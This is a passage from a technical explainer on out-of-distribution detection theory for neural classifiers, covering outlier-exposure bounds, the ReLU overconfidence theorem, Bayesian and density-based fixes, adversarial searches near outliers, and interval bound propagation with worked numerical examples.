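POEM kept a small advantage. DOE's 20-point improvement shrank to two points in one comparison and became a loss in the other. Mixing did much worse than ordinary outlier exposure, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its being designed for closely related classes. VOS made little difference in one comparison and made results worse in the other, and it did far worse than every method that trained on real pictures.

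Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these comparisons may be somewhat unfair. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, whereas the original POEM experiments used outliers from the start of training. Still, the size of an improvement clearly depends a lot on the auxiliary set and the training schedule.

POEM also had trouble with near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Wang, Fang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 35.1% for POEM and 29.4% for ordinary outlier exposure. The cause may be POEM's energy loss rather than its outlier selection, since the energy loss had also done badly on CIFAR-100 images in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests.

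### Training against every distribution within a set distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues wanted a method with a theorem about real outliers, the ones a system receives in use. They start from the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance you would have to move the inputs of one to turn it into the other. If the auxiliary outliers lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the real ones at 1 and 13, the shortest way to match them is to move the first by 1 and the second by 3, so the distance is the average, 2.

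Let R_in be a network's average loss on ordinary inputs, R_aux its average outlier loss on the auxiliary distribution, and R_real its average outlier loss on the real one. As before, λ is the weight of the outlier term. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between auxiliary and real outliers, and let L be a limit on how fast the outlier loss can change, so that moving an input by a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d. For ordinary outlier exposure, the trained network then satisfies, with high probability,

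R_in + λ R_real ≤ (lowest possible value of R_in + λ R_aux) + λ L W + sampling error

Moving the auxiliary outliers onto the real ones takes an average distance of W, and each unit of distance adds at most L to the loss, so R_real can exceed R_aux by at most L × W. Using more ordinary images and auxiliary outliers reduces the sampling error but not W.

Their method, DAL, trains against the worst distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the auxiliary one. Let R_ρ be the average outlier loss on that worst distribution. The bound becomes

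R_in + λ R_real ≤ (lowest possible value of R_in + λ R_ρ) + λ L × max(W − ρ, 0) + sampling error

If ρ is at least W, the distance term disappears, but the first term rises because the network has to be unsure about more inputs. If ρ were large enough to reach the ordinary images, the network would have to be both confident and unsure about the same images.

DivOE gives each outlier its own limit, whereas DAL gives them a shared budget. One outlier may move far if others stay where they are, as long as the average is at most ρ. For each batch, the program does the following:

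1. Compute the features of each auxiliary outlier and add a tiny random change p.
2. Adjust p in ten steps to maximise the outlier loss minus γ × (size of p), where γ is the price of moving.
3. Lower γ if the average size of p is below ρ, and raise it if the average is above ρ.
4. Update the network so that it is unsure about the changed features and still classifies the ordinary images correctly.

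DAL lowered a CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 on far outliers from 43.1% to 29.7%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as near outliers, it lowered FPR95 from 29.4% to 25.5%, though AUROC barely changed (94.2% to 94.3%). The second test suits DAL because CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection as the auxiliary outliers. The far outliers were less like the auxiliary ones, but DAL changes features rather than pictures, so it's hard to say how closely the altered outliers resembled either test group.

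The theorem requires that the losses have an upper limit, that the outlier loss change no faster than the speed limit L, and that the training data be independent samples from fixed distributions. Training must also find the best possible weights for the worst-case problem, which no one can ensure for a deep network. In addition, the theorem uses distances between inputs, but the actual program moves features, which keep changing as the network trains. The good test results therefore support the method but don't show that the bound holds for the finished network.

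### A distance that depends on the detector

Two sets of outliers can be far apart and still be equally easy to detect. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure that accounts for this. Its method, ALOE, trains a network to withstand small malicious changes to images, but the theorem behind ALOE also concerns the gap between auxiliary and real outliers.

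Consider a set of possible detectors, each of which accepts or rejects every input. Let e_aux(G) be the share of auxiliary outliers that detector G wrongly accepts, and e_real(G) the share of real ones. An outlier also counts as wrongly accepted if some small permitted change to it would make G accept it. The discrepancy is the largest value, over all pairs of detectors G and H in the set, of

D = [e_real(G) − e_real(H)] − [e_aux(G) − e_aux(H)]

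If D is small, a detector that beats another on the auxiliary outliers can't do much worse than it on the real ones. Let E_aux(G) be the average of G's error rate on ordinary inputs and its error rate on auxiliary outliers, and define E_real(G) in the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that

E_real(G) ≤ (lowest E_real of any detector in the set) + E_aux(G) + D/2

The proof compares G with the best detector H. Moving from auxiliary to real outliers can widen the difference between G's error and H's by at most D/2, because each detector's error on ordinary inputs stays the same. The bound is useful only if some detector in the set works well on the real outliers, G does well in training, and D is small.

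They illustrate this with three discs of radius 1 in a plane. Ordinary inputs fill a disc around the origin, auxiliary outliers a disc around (0, 3), and real outliers a disc around (3, 0). Each detector accepts the points within some distance r of the origin, and an attacker can move any point by 0.1. Every r between 1.1 and 1.9 separates the ordinary inputs from the auxiliary outliers, and also from the real ones, which are just as far from the origin. Each detector has the same error on both kinds of outlier, so D is 0, although the Wasserstein distance between the outlier discs is about 4.2.

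The result depends on allowing only circular detectors. Suppose we also allow one that accepts every point whose height is below 1.5. It accepts all the ordinary inputs and rejects all the auxiliary outliers, so its training error is zero. But it also accepts every real outlier, because none of them is higher than 1. With this detector included, D is 1 and the bound on the error is 1/2, which is exactly this detector's error. A neural network can represent both kinds of detector and many more, and training on the auxiliary outliers does not favor the circle. Similarly, when the auxiliary outliers were cars, they did not determine whether a detector would rely on fur or faces.

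### Why nobody can measure the gap in advance

Both bounds contain a number that depends on the real outliers. Suppose that ordinary inputs lie near 0 on a line and all the auxiliary outliers lie at 10. If the real outliers all lie at 11, W is 1, and if they all lie at 40, W is 30. The developer has the same data and the same trained network in both cases, so no calculation from them can give the right value of W for both.

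With λ = 0.5, L = 0.1 and ρ = 2, the distance term in the DAL bound is 0 in the first future. In the second it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 28 = 1.4, so the bound allows the average outlier loss to be 2.8 higher. For a classifier with three classes, an outlier loss 2.8 above the minimum corresponds to a confidence of about 99%. The bound is true in both futures, but in the second it doesn't rule out the overconfidence that the training was supposed to prevent.

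Wang, Fang and colleagues chose ρ by testing on auxiliary outliers that they had kept out of training. This doesn't solve the problem, because those outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, so the distance between the two sets' distributions is zero. Outliers collected after deployment can help estimate the distance to what the classifier meets in use, but only for kinds that have already appeared.

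For images, the bound would probably be useless even if somebody knew W. DAL measures the distance between two images by adding up the differences in all their colour values. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 of these, so changing each by at most 0.01 moves the picture a distance of at most about 31. If such a change can raise a ten-class classifier's confidence from 10% to 90%, its outlier loss rises by about 1.76, so L must be at least 0.057. If turning auxiliary outliers into real ones means changing each colour value by 0.2 on average, W is about 614 and L × W is at least 35. An average loss only 1.76 above the minimum would already allow 90% confidence on every outlier.

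### What the theorems are still good for

A conditional bound is useful when something other than the data limits the distance between real and auxiliary outliers. Engineers at a factory might know every foreign object that can get into a machine and have photographs of them all, so that real outliers differ from the auxiliary ones only through small changes in lighting. They could then justify a value for W. The bound would still cover only the average loss, which can be low even if the classifier is very confident on a few outliers.

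The bounds also separate the possible causes of failure. A larger sample of the same auxiliary outliers reduces only the sampling error. A different collection may reduce W, and a smoother network reduces L. Restricting the set of detectors can reduce the discrepancy D, but the set might then contain no good detector. Ming and colleagues found that three times as many random outliers barely helped, as one would expect if sampling error was not the main problem.

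The ALOE inequality also gives a lower bound on D. If a detector does well on auxiliary outliers and badly on a new kind, D must be at least twice the increase in error that remains after subtracting the best detector's error. In the disc example, the detector that uses height has an error of 0 in training and 1/2 on the real outliers, while the best detector has an error of 0, so D is at least 1. Good results on a new kind of outlier don't give an upper bound, because D depends on every pair of detectors the network could represent, and a test measures only the one that training produced.

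## Why are standard networks confident far from their data, and can that be prevented?

Outlier training controls a network's output only on the outliers it uses, so the network's confidence much further from the data depends on its design. Hein and colleagues proved that, for the most common design, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move further out in almost any direction. Their theorem makes no assumption about the training loss or the training data, so it also covers networks trained with outlier exposure.

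The theorem is about ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's other operations are multiplying by weights, adding, averaging, and taking maxima.

### A network with one input

Suppose a classifier with two classes takes a single number x. Class A occurs around x = 1, class B around x = 3, and the auxiliary outliers lie between 6 and 10. Confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, which a network with four ReLUs might compute as

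difference = 4 − 4 max(0, x − 1) + 6 max(0, x − 3) − 2 max(0, x − 5) + 0.1 max(0, x − 10)

Each ReLU switches on at a different point and changes the slope from there on.

| x | Slope just to the right | Difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (class A) | −4 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3 (class B) | 2 | −4 | 98.2% |
| 6 (outlier) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 (outermost outlier) | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% |
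| 40 | 0.1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 7 | 99.9% |

Outlier training can't improve on this because the logits are already equal on every auxiliary outlier, which makes the outlier loss as low as possible. The last ReLU outputs zero for every training input, so its weight of 0.1 never affects the loss. But that weight produces a logit difference of 7, and a confidence of 99.9%, seventy units beyond the outermost outlier. Adding an outlier at 80 would force the logits to be equal there, but a new slope could start just beyond it.

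Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would slowly shrink the 0.1 to zero in this toy network. In a real network, the weights that determine the outer slopes also help classify the training inputs, so the penalty can't simply remove them. Hein and colleagues used weight decay for all their networks and still found high confidence far from the training data.

### The proof

The general proof follows the same idea in five steps.

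1. **The network is linear in pieces.** For any input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the logit of class k has the form z(k) = v(k) · x + a(k). Here v(k) is a list of slopes, one per input value, and a(k) is a constant. N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own slopes and constants.
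2. **The regions are convex.** They have flat sides, and a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
3. **Every ray ends up in one region.** Multiply all the values of an input x by a growing factor α. If this ray left a region and came back, the stretch in between would have to lie inside the region too, by step 2. The ray can therefore visit each region only once. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that extends to infinity and stay there.
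4. **One logit pulls ahead.** In that last region, z(k) = α s(k) + a(k), where s(k) = v(k) · x is the rate at which the logit of class k grows. If class m has the highest rate, its lead over class k is α [s(m) − s(k)] + a(m) − a(k). The constants may delay this lead, but it grows without limit.
5. **Confidence tends to 1.** The probability of class m is 1/(1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

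Step 4 fails if two classes tie for the highest rate. If their lists of slopes differ, they tie only for inputs on a flat slice with no volume, so the theorem covers "almost every" direction. If their slopes were identical in a region, they could tie throughout it, so the theorem assumes that this never happens. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition in every outer region, though they don't prove that it can't.

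Breaking the condition wouldn't necessarily make the classifier less confident. In the one-input example, both logits have the same slope everywhere to the left of x = 1, so their difference stays at 4 and the classifier remains 98.2% confident however far left the input moves. Low confidence requires the constants to match as well as the slopes.

Dividing all the logits by a temperature T doesn't solve the problem either. With T = 10, the example network reaches 99.9% confidence at x = 710 instead of 80. A "none of these" class adds one more linear logit, which may grow fastest along some rays but not others.

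### Classifiers based on distance

Other kinds of classifier don't have this problem. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training points:

z(k) = sum over training points i of c(k, i) × exp(−γ × squared distance to point i)

Far from all the training points, every exponential is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the class probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. For two classes, add up the differences between their weights c over all training points, and let A be the largest such total for any pair. If the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

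r² ≥ (1/γ) × log[A / log(1 + Kε)]

then every class probability is within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives r ≥ 2.64. Any input at least that far from all the training points gets a confidence of at most 11%.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the distance measure reflects similarity between inputs, and Meinke and Hein note that Euclidean distance between pixel values does this poorly for images. Hein and colleagues offered the RBF result as evidence that well-behaved classifiers exist, and called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

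### Scaling up noise images

Hein and colleagues measured how far from the data overconfidence begins by multiplying the colour values of random noise images by a growing factor. They recorded the smallest factor at which the classifier became 99.9% confident and took the median over 10,000 trials. They also tested ACET, a variant of outlier training that searches near each noise image for the images on which the network is most confident and trains it to be unsure about them.

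Most of the scaled images are invalid because their colour values exceed the maximum of 1. In a further test, Hein and colleagues therefore set every value above 1 to 1 and counted how often the classifier was still more than 95% confident.

| Classifier | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary training | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
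|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, so the training affected the network well beyond the noise images it used. As the theorem predicts, ACET still didn't eliminate high confidence far from the data, and for CIFAR-100 it didn't even delay its onset.

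The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The clipped images show that ordinary networks can be overconfident within those limits too, but this was measured and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The clipping test also compares the two kinds of training on somewhat different images. At a factor of 8.1, about 12% of the colour values in a noise image remain below the maximum, so the clipped picture is white with many coloured specks. At 45.3, only about 2% do, so the picture is almost plain white. ACET's low figure for CIFAR-10 may partly reflect this difference. The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because the median factors are equal. In that comparison, the share of overconfident answers fell from 99.8% to zero.

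### Data without fixed limits

The objection about bounded inputs is weaker for tables of measurements, where a typing error or a wrong unit can make a value a thousand times too large. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the theorem to this case in *Know Your Limits*, showing that scaling a single input value is enough to drive confidence to 1, provided that this value affects every logit in the outermost region and no two of them equally.

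Some methods combine several networks (ensembles) or several runs of one network with random units switched off (dropout). Under similar conditions, their usual uncertainty scores settle at fixed values far from the data, but these values need not indicate certainty. If two networks are each certain of a different class, their average gives each class 50%, but if they agree, the average gives that class 100%. An ensemble's uncertainty far from the data therefore depends on whether its members happen to disagree there.

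In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) tested scaled values in five tabular datasets. They multiplied one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000 in intensive-care records and measurements of diabetic eye disease. For measurements of beans and wines, they used factors of 2 to 4 because overconfidence appeared at smaller factors.

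They also proved that if scaling a variable drives confidence to 1, at least one feature in the last hidden layer must grow without limit. Their detector therefore adds a penalty for features larger than those seen on ordinary data. Averaged over the five tables, this improved the AUROC of plain confidence on scaled inputs by 45.6%. The penalty can't detect an outlier whose features stay within the usual range, so it works as a supplement to another score.

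### Normalisation layers and transformers

Many newer networks contain layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each input's features so that they have a fixed mean and spread. Making an input a thousand times larger then gives much the same normalised features. The ReLU theorem doesn't apply to these networks, because dividing by the spread isn't linear. It still applies to networks with batch normalisation, which multiplies and shifts by fixed numbers after training.

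*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that if an infinitely wide network is trained to convergence on squared error and has at least one layer normalisation anywhere in it, its expected output has an upper limit that holds for all inputs. The expectation is an average over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. In tests on small real networks, the outputs of those without layer normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

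The guarantee depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that no single limit holds for all the weights that minimise the training loss, even with layer normalisation. Their main theorem is about predicting a number, so it doesn't directly apply to classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

More importantly, a network whose outputs are limited can still be very confident. Suppose a network normalises 256 features to mean 0 and variance 1 just before its last layer. The feature vector then has length √256 = 16, whatever the input. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has length 0.5, their logits can differ by at most 16 × 0.5 = 8, which still allows a confidence of 99.97%.

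Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normally include layer normalisation or a similar method. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that when the normalisation comes last, its scale and shift parameters limit the output in this way. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, transformers for tabular data showed only slight overconfidence on scaled inputs.

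That is an observation about particular networks, and transformers can fail on nearer outliers. In *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024), plain transformers trained on a simple set of bell-shaped clusters usually classified ordinary points well but tended to put outliers into the known classes. Some network sizes worked by chance, so small size alone doesn't explain the failures. None of these results proves that a transformer's confidence tends to either 100% or the minimum far from its data.

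### Averaging over uncertain weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian network instead keeps a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions over it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that, for two classes, doing this in the last layer alone can be enough to limit confidence far from the data.

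With a single feature f, the last layer multiplies f by a weight with mean μ and variance v. A standard approximation gives the averaged confidence as the two-class softmax of a logit difference of

μf / √(1 + (π/8) v f²)

For large f, the top and bottom of this fraction both grow in proportion to f, so it approaches a constant, μ/√(πv/8). With μ = 1 and v = 0.25, confidence cannot exceed 96%, however far the input is from the training data. Raising v to 4 lowers this limit to 69%, but it also lowers confidence on an ordinary input with f = 2 from 84% to 68%.

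The theorem shows only that confidence stays below 100%, which doesn't mean the network is unsure. Its proof covers only two classes and relies on the approximation. The same three researchers went further in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They observed that the variance of a Bayesian ReLU network's logits grows with the square of the distance from the data, and they added a random term whose variance grows with the cube.

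The square root in the denominator then grows as distance to the power 1.5, while the numerator still grows in proportion to distance. The fraction therefore shrinks toward zero, and the class probabilities become nearly equal. The method works for any number of classes and can be added to a trained Bayesian network without changing its average logits. The proof again uses approximations, including a linear approximation of how the network depends on its weights.

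### Adding densities to the classifier

Meinke and Hein had already found a repair for ordinary networks, which they called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It leaves the ReLU classifier in place but combines its output with two explicit estimates of density, p_in for the in-distribution and p_out for the auxiliary outliers. If the classifier gives class k the probability q(k), the final probability is

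p(k) = [p_in q(k) + λ p_out/K] / [p_in + λ p_out]

This formula gives the ideal output under outlier exposure, but it is undefined where both densities are zero. CCU's density estimates are positive everywhere, so its output is defined for every input.

Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped hills. A hill with centre c and width σ contributes its height times exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance to c. Meinke and Hein train the classifier and both mixtures together. The loss applies outlier exposure to the combined probabilities and is also lower when the mixtures fit the training data better. After each step, the program widens any outlier hill that is less than twice as wide as the widest ordinary hill.

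The difference in width is what makes the proof possible. A wider hill falls off more slowly, so far enough away it is always the higher of the two, even if its centre is further from the input. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and there is one hill of each kind. The ordinary hill has its centre at 0 and width 1, and the outlier hill has its centre at 3 and width 2. The ratio of the densities is

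p_in/p_out = 2 exp[−x²/2 + (x − 3)²/8]

Suppose also that there are ten classes, that λ = 1, and that the ReLU classifier is 100% confident about every input.

| x | p_in/p_out | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (centre of the outliers) | 0.022 | 12.0% |
| 0 (centre of the ordinary inputs) | 6.16 | 87.4% |
| −3 | 2 | 70.0% |
| −5 | 0.022 | 12.0% |
| −6 | 0.0008 | 10.1% |

All the outliers are on the right, yet confidence also falls to the minimum on the left. But at −3, which is three widths from the centre of the ordinary data, the classifier is still 70% confident.

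### The distance theorem

Meinke and Hein's theorem specifies a distance beyond which the classifier is certain to be unsure. For an input x, take the ordinary hill whose centre is closest, measured in widths of that hill, and an outlier hill. Let σ and θ be their widths and D the distance between their centres. Let Δ = θ²/σ² − 1, and let h be the total height of all the ordinary hills divided by the height of the outlier hill. Finally, let e be the distance from the ordinary hill's centre to the training point nearest to x. If x is at least

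e + D × (2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ × √(2 log[(K − 1)h/(ελ)]/Δ)

away from every training point, each class has a probability of at most (1 + ε)/K. The printed theorem lacks the 2 in front of the logarithm, but the steps of its proof require it.

In the example, σ = 1, θ = 2, D = 3, Δ = 3 and h = 2. If the training points lie between −1 and 1, then e = 1 for inputs on the left. For a confidence of at most 11%, ε is 0.1, and the distance is 1 + 3.73 + 3.72 = 8.45. The theorem therefore guarantees confidence of at most 11% for every x below −9.45. Confidence drops to that level at about −5.2, so the bound holds but is loose.

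A second result limits confidence throughout a ball of radius R around a chosen input. No point in the ball is closer to an ordinary centre than the ball's own centre is, minus R, and none is further from an outlier centre than the ball's centre is, plus R. Putting these distances into the two mixtures gives the highest possible p_in and the lowest possible p_out. Their ratio b limits the confidence to

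(1/K) × (1 + Kb/λ)/(1 + b/λ)

For the ball of radius 1 around x = −8, the distances are 7 and 12, b is 0.003, and the confidence is at most 10.3%. For radius 2, the distances are 6 and 13, b is 45.5, and the bound is 98%, which is too high to be useful. The true maximum confidence in the larger ball is only 10.1%. The bound is loose because it combines the highest p_in, at x = −6, with the lowest p_out, at x = −10, although no single input has both.

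### The test on noise images

Meinke and Hein tested the ball guarantee on 200 images of uniform noise for each of five datasets. Around each image, they calculated the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. They then searched each ball for the image that made each classifier most confident, taking 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. The table gives the AUROC.

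| In-distribution | Outlier exposure, plain noise | Outlier exposure, after search | ACET, after search | CCU, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 35.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 97.6% | 35.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.1% | 2.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

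On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure separated plain noise from ordinary images almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to zero after the search. On all five datasets, each of the 200 balls contained an image on which the network trained with outlier exposure was more confident than on a typical ordinary image.

The test favours CCU because Meinke and Hein chose the balls based on where CCU has a guarantee. ACET did almost as well without a guarantee, though its success depended on the training images. A version of ACET trained around uniform noise, with a differently shaped region, scored only 35.9% on CIFAR-10.

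CCU's 100% also comes from a search. The proved figure for CIFAR-10 is 94.71%, because CCU gave 5.29% of the genuine test images a confidence below 11%, and the proof can't rule out that an image in one of the balls scores higher than those. The proved figure is 99.92% for house numbers and 98.70% for CIFAR-100.

CCU lost little performance in ordinary use. Its error rate was 5.8% on CIFAR-10, against 5.6% for ordinary training, and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, against 23.3%. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 images as near outliers, CCU's AUROC was 94.2%, about one point below that of outlier exposure.

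### Why the guarantee is weak close to real images

Noise is an easy case for this proof because of how CCU measures distance. Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar colours, so images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. CCU uses a form of the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies changes in the directions with little variation, here by a factor of up to 1,000. Noise varies freely in those directions, so it is very far from every real image.

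A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has much the same statistics as the training photographs. A mixture of a hundred Gaussians can't separate the two, so p_in may not be small compared with p_out. The formula then returns a value close to the ReLU classifier's confidence, which the proof does not limit. Meinke and colleagues give this as the reason CCU has no guarantee for such inputs. More powerful density models might separate them better, but Meinke and Hein avoided those because nobody could control their estimates far from the data, and some are known to assign very high likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

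Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the weakness by searching for changes of at most 0.01 to each colour value. Under these changes, CCU's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images fell from 93.0% to 23.3%. It fell from 97.1% to 14.8% for house numbers and from 99.3% to 38.2% for classrooms, but stayed at 100% for uniform noise.

CCU's guaranteed AUROC was zero in all these tests, even on noise, where the search found no failure. This is probably because the region limits each colour value separately, which allows changes in the directions that CCU's distance weights most heavily. A region that looks tiny can therefore be very large by that distance, and the bound over a ball containing it is then useless. Meinke and colleagues later built a network that keeps the guarantee far from the data without density models and also has certificates around natural outliers.

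## Can a network be kept unsure throughout the neighbourhood of an outlier?

A classifier can be unsure about an outlier and still be very confident about an almost identical image. One remedy is to search around each training outlier for the image that gets the highest confidence, and train on that image instead. Another is to calculate an upper limit on confidence for the whole neighbourhood and train the classifier to lower that limit. Training on the images found by searching can make confident images rarer or harder to find, but only the calculated limit can prove that there are none.

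### Training on the worst images found

CEDA, one of the methods Hein and colleagues developed, trains a classifier to be unsure about noise images but does not train it on the images around them. To test it, they took new noise images and searched for changes that raised the classifier's confidence. Each colour value could move by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large change to a photograph, but altered noise still looks like noise. The table gives the AUROC.

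| Classifier | CEDA, unaltered noise | Ordinary training, after search | CEDA, after search | ACET, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 100.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 99.8% |

CEDA detects unaltered noise perfectly. But when someone searches near the noise for images that raise the network's confidence, CEDA does hardly better than ordinary training, except on digits. On CIFAR-10, the CEDA network's mean confidence on the images found was 98.5%.

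ACET, which trains on the worst images that a search finds nearby, approximates this loss:

loss = average over labelled inputs of −log p(y) + λ × average over noise images of (highest log confidence nearby)

Searching in every training step makes training much slower. But it raised the CIFAR-10 score after search from 3.2% to 99.9%, with a mean confidence of 11.2%, and the classification error was about the same as after ordinary training.

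ACET's results on photographs varied. With classroom pictures as outliers, it raised the house-number classifier's AUROC from 94.5% to 99.7%. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC was 85.2%, against 85.6% for ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained ACET around web photographs instead of noise, allowing each colour value to change by at most 0.01. With house numbers as outliers, their CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC fell from 96.6% to 88.0% after a search, compared with a fall from 97.6% to 3.7% for a classifier trained with plain outlier exposure. ACET's accuracy was 89.3%, slightly below the 90.7% for outlier exposure.

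### Harder outliers and a second look

The group that proposed ALOE also combined worst-case training with a better choice of outliers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, give the classifier an extra "none of these" output and repeat three steps in each epoch:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates from the auxiliary set and rank them, starting with those that the network finds hardest to recognise as outliers.
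2. For CIFAR-10, skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, skip the first 200,000.
3. Train on the chosen outliers, replacing half of each batch with the worst images that a search finds nearby.

Skipping the hardest candidates probably helps because some of them show the known classes. After a search, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC averaged 88.9% over six sets of test outliers, compared with 78.1% for ACET and 0.3% for outlier exposure.

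Meinke and colleagues then retested the published networks with several kinds of search, including one that needs no gradients, and kept the worst result for each image. They limited the changes to about a third of the size that the networks had been trained to withstand. They also retrained both methods with these smaller changes and with OpenImages as the auxiliary set. The table gives the AUROC on house numbers after the search.

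| Network | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM, as published | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| ATOM, retrained | 24.1% | 67.0% |
| ACET, as published by ATOM's developers | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| ACET, retrained | 4.6% | 0.7% |

ATOM's apparent robustness had mostly disappeared. ACET's held up in one case out of four, so worst-case training can work, but nobody could have identified the successes from the ordinary test results, because all eight networks had an AUROC of at least 90% on unaltered house numbers. The retrained ATOM network that scored 67.0% was also less accurate than outlier exposure, at 68.3% against 77.3%.

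### Why a failed search proves nothing

A search can fail simply because the confidence is flat where it starts. Suppose a classifier with two classes takes a single number x, an outlier lies at 0, and its neighbourhood runs from −1 to 1. Let the difference between the two logits be

difference = 50 × max(0, x − 0.9)

The difference is zero and the confidence is 50% up to x = 0.9, but at x = 1 the difference is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. The slope at the outlier is zero, so a gradient search that starts there doesn't move.

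Random starting points help in this example because 5% of them land in the last stretch, where the slope leads upwards. But a CIFAR picture has 3,072 inputs, and if just ten of them all had to lie in such a stretch, the chance would be 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion.

Outlier training makes flat regions likely because its loss is lowest when the output is constant around each outlier. Training against a search has a further weakness, which is that the loss falls just as much when the search stops finding confident images as when training removes them. A stronger search may then find confident images that the weaker one missed.

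### Bounding a whole neighbourhood at once

Interval bound propagation avoids searching by calculating, for each unit in the network, a range that is certain to contain the unit's output for every input in the neighbourhood. It starts with the ranges of the colour values and works layer by layer. To find the top of a unit's range, it multiplies each positive weight by the highest value its input can take and each negative weight by the lowest.

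An example network has two inputs and two ReLU units, and its output g measures the evidence that a picture is ordinary. The input picture has colour values 0.9 and 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | At the picture | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| x2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
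| g = 2.6 − 10 h1 − 5 h2 | −4.4 | −7.4 | −1.4 |

Both weights in the last row are negative, so g is highest when h1 and h2 are lowest: 2.6 − 10 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.0 = −1.4. The probability that an input is ordinary is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which is 1.2% for the picture itself and at most 19.8% anywhere in the neighbourhood.

The true maximum is only 8.3%, at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4. The bound is loose because h1 is lowest when x2 is 0.4, while h2 is lowest when x2 is 0.2, and no picture has both values. Each further layer can loosen the bound in the same way, so in a deep network the ranges can become too wide to be useful. However, the calculation takes little compute, because it needs only two numbers per unit. It is also a formula in the weights, so training can tighten the ranges by gradient descent.

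### GOOD: bounding the whole classifier

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied this to an entire classifier in a method called GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. For each pair of classes k and l, they calculate u(k, l), the largest lead in logits that class k could have over class l anywhere in the neighbourhood. The confidence in class k is then at most

1/[exp(−u(k, 1)) + … + exp(−u(k, K))]

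where u(k, k) is zero. With ten classes, if no class can lead another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. If a lead of 5 is possible, the limit is 94%. The 22.7% bound around the chimpanzee is what this formula gives for a lead of about 0.97 over every other class.

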